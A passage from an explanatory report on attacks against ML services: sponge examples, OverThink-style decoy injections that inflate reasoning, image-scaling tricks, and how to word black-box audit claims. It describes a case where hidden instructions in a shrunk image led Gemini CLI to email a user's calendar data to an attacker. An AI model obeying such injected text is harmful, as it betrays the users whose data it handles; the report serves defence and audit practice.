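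Image classifiers were much harder to slow down. Software usually crops or resizes every picture to the same dimensions before the network receives it, so an attack can only work by reducing the number of zeros in the network's calculations. On a simulated chip that skips zeros, the best attack on ResNet-18 raised the share of non-zero values after ReLU from 59.6% to 68.5%, but energy use rose by only about 3%. Also on this chip, the increase in energy use across all the classifiers was between 1% and 3%. On a real graphics processor, the differences were too small to measure reliably.

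The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, without knowing anything about its internals. They used response time to guide the search and limited each input to 50 characters. The slowest inputs took about 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text. This 6,000-fold difference is partly due to how fast the ordinary translations were. The service replied to some of these short inputs with thousands of characters. Slow strings often became fast in later rounds, probably because Azure had cached them, but the search kept finding new slow strings.

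An attacker who can't measure anything can reuse sponge examples made for another model, though these did much less damage. On a graphics processor, strings made for one translator multiplied its energy use by 41 and that of three other translators by 1.8 to 2.8.

All these attacks leave the model unchanged. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) instead describes an attack during training, in which an attacker who controls a few of the model's updates can make it use more energy and time on every input. An ordinary picture is then enough to trigger the slowdown, so there is no adversarial example to find.

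### Making language models reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the amount of computation they use varies even more. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a benchmark on which such models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary, even with no attacker involved. An attacker only has to make this happen more often.

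*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack on applications that give a reasoning model text from untrusted sources, such as web pages. The attacker hides a decoy problem in the text. The model works through the decoy as well as the user's question but still gives the expected answer, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The researchers used up to 200 questions from each dataset. The attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 46 on SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions), up to 27 on FreshQA (factual questions), and up to 12.7 in early tests on coding agents. When the input included pictures as well as text, the largest increase was 2.7 times. Filters, paraphrasing and guardrails against injected instructions were largely ineffective.

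Suppose a question normally takes 500 reasoning tokens and the model generates 100 per second. Reasoning 46 times as long takes 23,000 tokens, which increases the wait from 5 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. The application's operator also pays for the extra tokens.

Later attacks put the text further from the user's question. *CODE* (2026) plants documents in the collection that a model searches, using contradictions to prolong its reasoning. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) places text in the surroundings of a robot controlled by a model that reads images. The strongest triggers combined a quantitative problem, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a rule for formatting the answer, while arbitrary text did not reliably slow the model.

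The robot attack also uses a genetic algorithm, but generating a full reply for every candidate would take too long. The researchers found that words such as "analysis" and "ethical" in the first 32 tokens of output were a good sign of a long reply, so they ranked most candidates by those words and ran only the best few in full. The search therefore relies mainly on the model's output, whereas the attack on Azure relied on response times.

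### Neither a leak nor, always, a wrong answer

Sponge examples increase the time and energy a model uses, both of which side-channel attacks can measure. Shumailov and colleagues write that a neural network's energy use depends on its input, as in side-channel attacks on cryptographic systems, but that the main result here is a denial of service, not a leak of confidential information. In the criterion's notation, the attacker makes the trace T larger but doesn't need to learn anything from it.

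An attacker searching for a sponge example can still use a side channel. Measuring response times shows which strings the system handles inefficiently, and this can reveal something about the tokeniser or the model that the replies do not. But a sponge example slows the system down even if nobody measures the response time.

Whether a sponge example is an adversarial example depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In *OverThink*, the model still gives the expected answer, so the output Y is not wrong, and by this report's criterion the attack belongs to neither category. If an unreasonable delay counts as misbehaviour, the input is an adversarial example. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) takes this broader view and describes the attacks as a new adversarial threat to deep learning.

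Vassilev and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying attacks by the harm they cause. They list energy-latency attacks under availability, but only in their index for predictive models. For generative models, the availability heading lists data poisoning and two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides or adds to the model's instructions. *OverThink* describes its decoys as injected prompts, so its attack would come under prompt injection there. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* has a separate category for attacks on the length of reasoning, including prompts that make a model think too little, which save computing time but can produce wrong answers.

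If these attacks are classified as a problem of availability, whoever runs the service has to do much of the work of defending against them. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs take before deployment and setting a limit, so that any input that exceeds it returns an error. Limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because each sponge example takes more time or energy to process, so the attacker doesn't need to send more requests.

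A cut-off works well when the attacker sends the input, as with Azure, because only the attacker gets the error message. It works less well when the attacker has planted text in a web page. The cut-off still limits the resources the attack uses, but the person whose question led the model to that page gets no answer. A cut-off is also not enough for a self-driving car, which needs a decision in time. Shumailov and colleagues say such systems must be designed for the worst case, with a fallback such as slowing to a stop.

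A provider could also make every request take as long and use as much energy as the most demanding one. This would remove the differences in time and energy use that sponge examples exploit and that reveal secrets to side-channel attackers. But it would waste time and energy on every easier request.

### How a picture changes when software shrinks it

Image classifiers resist sponge examples partly because software resizes their inputs, but resizing creates another weakness. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made a picture that looks like a sheep at full size and a wolf when shrunk. Baidu's image service labelled a picture made this way "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

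Suppose a service shrinks a row of eight pixels to two. With the simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, it copies one pixel from each group of four, for instance the first and the fifth, and discards the other six. If every pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the small row is 200, 200. If an attacker changes the first and fifth pixels to 0, the small row becomes completely black, even though six of the eight pixels in the full-size row are still light.

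| How the software shrinks the row | Original: 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | Altered: 0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first and fifth pixels | 200, 200 | 0, 0 |
| Averages each group of four | 200, 200 | 150, 150 |
| Replaces the first and fifth pixels with the median of their neighbours, then copies them | 200, 200 | 200, 200 |

In a whole picture, the software also skips rows. Shrinking each side by a factor of four keeps only one pixel in 16, so the attacker can leave the other 15 unchanged.

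Other methods combine several neighbouring pixels into each new one, giving those near the centre more weight. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, showed that the share of pixels that matter, r, is limited by

r ≤ (σ / β)²

when the shrinking is the same in both directions. Here β is the factor by which each side shrinks, and σ is the width in pixels of the area that the method combines. For a factor of four, a width of 1 uses at most 6.25% of the pixels and a width of 2 at most 25%. A width of 4 can use all of them, and the attacker then has nowhere to hide the second picture. An attacker usually can't choose σ but can increase β by uploading a larger picture.

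To make the altered picture, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a source picture S that makes it shrink to a target picture T′:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T′‖∞ ≤ ε

Every pixel must also stay within the permitted range. The problem resembles Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples, but with the scaling function in place of the classifier. The scaling function is a weighted sum of pixels and is much easier to work with than a neural network.

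### Finding out how a service resizes pictures

The attacker needs to know the model's input size and scaling method. Both are easy to guess because developers often use open-source libraries with few options. To find the settings of cloud services, Xiao and colleagues tested 100 possible input sizes, two libraries and three scaling methods, or 600 combinations. They hid four animals in each test picture, and each animal would appear only under its own combination. If the service reported a zebra, for example, it was probably using the zebra's combination. Covering all the combinations took 150 pictures and a few minutes.

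The labels therefore reveal part of the internals, but as documented output they are not a side channel.

Xiao and colleagues then hid an image of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services all gave each photograph "sheep" or "goat" as its top label. Results from Microsoft's Azure vision service were less clear.

Newer systems can accept pictures of many sizes, but their software often still shrinks large ones. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that reveal written instructions when shrunk. One method brightens selected pixels in a dark area so that in the smaller version the background turns red and the hidden letters stay black. The researchers used test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to identify each system's scaling method.

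They used such a picture to steal a user's Google Calendar data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. When the user uploaded the harmless-looking picture, the model followed the hidden instructions and emailed the data to the attacker. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that lets programs act in other applications, with a default setting that approved every action without asking. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company.

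The system sent the calendar data out in an email rather than leaking it through timing or power use. A scaling attack can therefore be used to steal secrets without a side channel.

### Defences against scaling attacks

The most direct defence is to use every pixel, as area scaling does by averaging all the pixels in each group (second row of the table). To make the small row black, the attacker would have to blacken all eight pixels, which anyone could see. However, averaging leaves faint traces of the attack, and Quiring and colleagues found that these could still make the classifier mislabel the image, even when it no longer chose the attacker's label.

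Their second defence repairs the picture before shrinking it. Software identifies the pixels that the scaling method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method will also use. To control the median, an attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours on average. The repair takes longer for larger pictures, which may matter for real-time systems.

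The attack's success also depends on the scaling library. In 2020, most OpenCV and TensorFlow methods combined pixels from an area of fixed width, while Pillow widened the area as the picture shrank, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring and colleagues showed attack pictures to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most attacks when the picture shrank by a factor of more than five. With two Pillow methods that widen the area, they always spotted the hidden picture. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) also concludes that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some common tools are vulnerable by default. The 2025 attacks show that not every provider applied a simple, known remedy.

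Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads, or showing users exactly what the model will receive, rather than searching for the least vulnerable scaling method. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so users could not have seen the hidden text. The strongest defence, according to Trail of Bits, is to require the user's confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. This would also limit other kinds of prompt injection, including those described in a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk summary. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* extends the idea to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

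### Whether the classifier made a mistake

The Baidu service labelled the sheep picture "Grey Wolf" because resizing had turned it into a picture of a wolf before it reached the classifier. The classifier labelled its input correctly, even though the service's answer was wrong for the picture the user sent. Unlike the panda error, this one arises outside the learned function, so changing the resizing code would fix it without changing the model's weights.

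By the criterion used here, the altered sheep picture is an adversarial example for the whole service but not for the classifier alone. As with the phone's motion sensor, the answer depends on which system is meant. NIST's definition refers to misbehaviour "of a machine learning model", which favours considering only the classifier.

Researchers generally describe scaling attacks as having the same effect as adversarial examples but a different cause. Xiao and colleagues say that adversarial examples target the model, while their attack targets the processing before it. They also distinguish the attack from ordinary software bugs, because the weakness is in the scaling method, not a programmer's mistake. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attacks would work even on a network perfectly robust to adversarial examples. Trail of Bits hides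 pictures that contain instructions, and calls its attack a prompt injection.

Vassilev and colleagues do not list scaling attacks separately in their index. A scaling attack that gets a picture misclassified could count as evasion, since the attacker changed an input and got a wrong prediction. However, they leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and the resizing library could be considered part of the platform.

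If a company classifies the attack as evasion, it may assign the job of fixing it to the people who train the model. Adversarial training would not help, because teaching a classifier to label a clear picture of a wolf as a sheep would make it worse. The developers who choose the resizing method can fix the problem, and so can the library maintainers, by changing the defaults. When a model can act on what it reads, the people who design its permissions can also help.

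Fixing the resizing code alone may not be enough. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) treats the scaling method and the model as vulnerable parts of one system, and describes a label-only attack that searches for weaknesses in both at once. The small picture no longer needs to look like a wolf, as long as it crosses the classifier's decision boundary. Most existing scaling defences failed against this attack, according to the paper, so developers need to test a defence together with the model it protects.

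## How to check whether a black-box test is revealing internals

Xiao and colleagues had black-box access to several services and learned part of their internals, namely how they resized pictures, by sending test images and reading the labels. In other tests described as black-box, the tester starts with knowledge that no outsider has, or uses more of each reply than the label. To tell these tests apart, a reader has to find out what the tester observed, what the tester knew beforehand, and which of these the result depended on.

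### Levels of access in audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box to describe an outside auditor's access. In their usage, grey-box access can include a model's neuron activity or its next-token probabilities, and white-box access includes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). They add outside-the-box access, which means access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

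They conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. Calling an audit "black-box" doesn't make the access clear, because people disagree in auditing too about whether the term covers scores. The table compares their scheme with NIST's and with the one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

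| What the tester has | NIST | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Scores or token probabilities | Black-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Knowledge of the training data | Grey-box | Outside-the-box | A separate category, "model information" |

In other respects, Charnock and colleagues use "black-box" broadly, so that it can include reading a model's raw reasoning, switching off its safety filters, and testing a version that the developer never trained to refuse requests. Their lowest overall level, AL1, combines black-box access with "minimal" information, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a list of known vulnerabilities. Customers of a commercial service normally lack most of these.

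Neither paper's list of access methods includes response times, which a tester can measure without the developer's permission. A truthful report of black-box access therefore doesn't rule out a timing side channel.

Many reports do not state the auditors' level of access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems. Only seven gave any information about the auditors' access and resources, and none of the seven got full marks for it. Of 21 governance frameworks, two called for that information.

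Guidance from 2026 recommends disclosing more. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends reporting any limits on access and whether the tested version differs from the released one. OpenAI, which published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), lists in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* what evaluators should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, proposes disclosing enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. A tester could supply every item on OpenAI's list without mentioning that the attack program read the confidence scores.

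### What the tester observed

The first check is to list everything that reached the tester or the tester's software, even if nobody meant to use it, because an attack program may read a field that its user has forgotten. The safest record is the complete replies, including headers, with the time of each request and reply.

| Item | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores | How the output changes near a given input, or all the weights of a linear model |
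| Token counts | How the system splits up text, or how much of a prompt was in the cache |
| Error messages | The permitted input sizes, or the name of a software library |
| Version identifiers | Which model answered, and when the provider replaced it |
| Visible reasoning | Hidden instructions, or the reason for a refusal |
| Response times | Caching, or the type of model |

The tester then marks each item as documented (Y in the criterion's notation) or undocumented (T). An error message that accidentally includes a software library's name is undocumented.

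Data that a test returns can reveal internals even if the attack never uses it. For example, a tester who saves thousands of long lists of log-probabilities can calculate a language model's width from the rank of the matrix they form. Charnock and colleagues count this among the security risks of giving evaluators grey-box access.

### What the tester knew beforehand

The second list covers what the tester knew before the first query. Besides knowledge of the architecture, NIST's taxonomy mentions two common grey-box assumptions: having data distributed like the training data, and knowing which features the system extracts from an input before running the model. The list should also include the resizing method, the system prompt and any defences the tester knew about.

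An attacker's prior knowledge can matter as much as the model's replies. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker could observe and what data and models the attacker already had. In one experiment, Square Attack, which uses the scores for every class, needed an average of 2,317 queries per picture. In a second version, the attacker also had four substitute models, first tried adversarial examples made on those, and ran Square Attack only on the pictures for which these examples failed. The average fell to 117 queries. Both versions succeeded every time and used the same scores, so a list of what the attacker observed would not explain the difference.

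The check should also cover where the attack inputs came from. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box attacks on openly available models. An outsider could also prepare inputs this way. But if a tester prepares them using the target's own weights, or an unreleased earlier version, then submits them through the public interface, only the last step is black-box.

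### Rerunning the attack with items withheld

To find out which of the listed items the attack actually used, the tester repeats the attack with a different item removed each time. A small program between the service and the attack can delete a field from every reply, or hold each reply until a fixed time after the request. The tester keeps the pictures, the query limit and the model version the same.

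*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends that evaluators record each refinement they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. This guidance covers automated tests of ability and excludes adversarial testing, but the same record would be useful here.

Prior knowledge is harder to withhold because a tester can't forget it. One solution is to give the task to a second tester who never had the information. Another is to replace that information with something an outsider could get, for example by training a substitute model on public photographs instead of the target's training data.

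Suppose a tester attacks an image service three times, with these invented results:

| Run | Scores | Response times | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Available | Available | 92% |
| 2 | Withheld | Available | 61% |
| 3 | Withheld | Equalised | 61% |

Withholding the scores lowers the attack's 92% result by 31 percentage points, and then equalising the response times lowers it no further. The tester can say that the 92% result depended on the scores and that the label-only result did not depend on timing.

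If equalising response times doesn't change the attack's success rate, the service may still leak information through timing. An attack program that never measures response times won't be affected by the change, even if the leak is large. Finding such a leak takes a separate audit that compares many response times, as Gu and colleagues did for prompt caching.

Withholding one item at a time can also miss the effect of items that carry the same information. If a service returns both a score and a "high", "medium" or "low" confidence rating, an attack that can use either may work almost as well without one of them. The tester should therefore also start from the label alone and add items back one by one. For example, comparing runs with and without equalised response times would show whether timing helps an attack that already has the scores.

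The second run also needs a different attack, ideally the best available label-only method, such as HopSkipJump. A score-based attack usually stops working without scores, so its failure wouldn't show what an attacker could do with labels alone. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score, and a label-only attack called SignFlip still beat it over most of the range they tested. An attacker who sees scores can always ignore them, so more information can't make the best possible attack worse. The result only shows that nobody had yet found a good way to use that single score. Likewise, the 31-point gap is between two particular attacks, and a better label-only attack would narrow it.

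The query limit also affects the gap. Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success rate stops rising. In their tests of adversarial examples made on substitute models, one method's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer. If the label-only attack in the example reached 90% after a million queries, the scores would mainly save the attacker time and money.

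### How many images are enough

The three runs should use the same images, so that the tester can compare the results picture by picture. Suppose there are 100 images. Both attacks succeed on 59, only the score-based attack succeeds on 33, only the label-only attack succeeds on 2, and both fail on 6. The success rates are then 92% and 61%. Only the 35 images with different results say anything about the difference. Its standard error is

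√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of images, b is the number on which only the first attack succeeds and c is the number on which only the second does. With b = 33 and c = 2, the standard error is about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 21 to 41 points. A hundred images are therefore plenty to show that the scores matter, though not to establish that they are worth exactly 31 points.

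Showing that timing does not matter takes many more. Most attacks involve random choices, so some pictures will succeed in one run and fail in the next even if nothing has changed. Suppose 5 of the 100 images succeed only with the real response times and another 5 only with the equalised ones. The difference is zero, but the standard error is 3.2 points, so timing could still be adding or removing about 6 points. When the difference is close to zero, the number of images needed for a margin of error m is roughly

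n = 3.84 · q / m²

where q is the share of images whose result changes between the runs. With q at 10%, a margin of 2 points takes 960 images, and a margin of 1 point takes 3,840. Running the unchanged attack twice gives an estimate of q before the main test begins.

A tester who withholds many items will see some differences by chance. If six items have no effect and each is tested independently with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Lowering the threshold for each test to 5%/6, or about 0.8%, brings the overall chance below 5%.

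### When a restricted test makes a system look secure

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and withhold information that real attackers have. Suppose a service returns scores for every class to every customer, but the tester wants a strict black-box test and uses only the labels. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using all the scores succeeded almost every time. A tester who relied on the label-only result would call the service fairly robust, even though a customer who used the scores could almost always fool it.

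Outsiders may also have more than query access, because some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, but note that ordinary customers could do it to GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. A test that only sends prompts would miss this vulnerability. Similarly, a tester who sends pictures to a microcontroller and reads only its labels would miss the logits that Coqueret and Sentieys measured with a probe. That omission matters much more for a device sold in shops, which an attacker can buy and probe, than for one in a guarded building.

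Attackers may also have more time than testers, since they can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

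Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. They also argue that a weak audit can create false confidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and stresses its advantages, including that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. It leaves open when auditors need more access.

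How much access a tester should have depends on the claim being tested. To estimate how often present-day outsiders would succeed, the tester should have the same access they do, including any side channel they could measure. To claim that a model resists attackers in general, the tester needs to use the strongest attacks available, which usually require white-box access. Resistance to those attacks is better evidence for that claim than resistance to label-only queries alone.

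### Wording a black-box claim

The last check is to decide which items on the two lists a real outsider would have. In the invented example, that depends on where the scores came from. If the service documents them and sends them to every customer, the figure for outsiders is 92%. If the tester got them through a debugging mode that customers can't use, the attack depended on internals and the figure is 61%. If the tester inferred them from the device's power draw, the figure depends on which outsiders can get close enough to the device to measure that.

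A claim that gives readers what they need might read:

> The attack changed the top label of 92% of 1,000 images using the confidence scores that every customer receives, and of 61% using labels alone. Equalising response times changed the label-only result by no more than 2 percentage points. Each attempt used at most 10,000 queries. The tester knew the input size from the public documentation, did not know the architecture, and used no substitute model. All runs used the version now on sale.

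With this wording, the choice between "black-box" and "grey-box" matters much less. A tester may have to keep some details confidential, such as a working attack on a live service. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive information, which at least shows readers that something is missing.

When a report describes an attack only as "black-box", the attack's name often shows whether it used scores, as Square Attack does, or only labels, as HopSkipJump does. An average of 100 queries per picture would be very low for a label-only attack, and suggests that the tester had scores or a good substitute model. Neither clue is proof, because researchers adapt attacks, so a reader who needs to be sure has to ask for the logs.

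### Choosing a repair

The withholding tests also help decide who should fix the problem. In the example, the attack still succeeds on 61% of images with access only to labels. Changing the serving software or removing the scores would not help with those images. The developer has to make the model itself more robust, for instance by adversarial training.

The other 31 points depend on the returned scores. The provider could remove the scores, round them or return fewer of them, but this would make the service less useful to customers who use them. Removing them could at best limit the attack to its label-only result, and only if attackers stop at the same number of queries. Rounding needs a separate test because an attack may still be able to use the rounded scores.

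If equalising the response times had lowered the success rate, the server engineers would have to fix the leak, perhaps by separating customers' caches, because retraining the model would not remove it. If an attack works only when the tester knows how the service resizes pictures, changing the resizing method would be better than keeping it secret, because outsiders can work it out from the labels.

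Black-box results reveal little about which part of a model is at fault. Casper and colleagues note that the main fix these results allow is training on the inputs that caused failures, which may leave the underlying problem in place. A developer with white-box access can look for the cause inside the model and try to fix it directly.

After any repair, the tester should repeat all the runs, because a change that defeats one attack may do little against another. Suppose retraining cuts the label-only success rate from 61% to 20%, but the attack that uses scores still succeeds on 70% of images. If the service still sends scores to customers, the report should give 70% as the main result.
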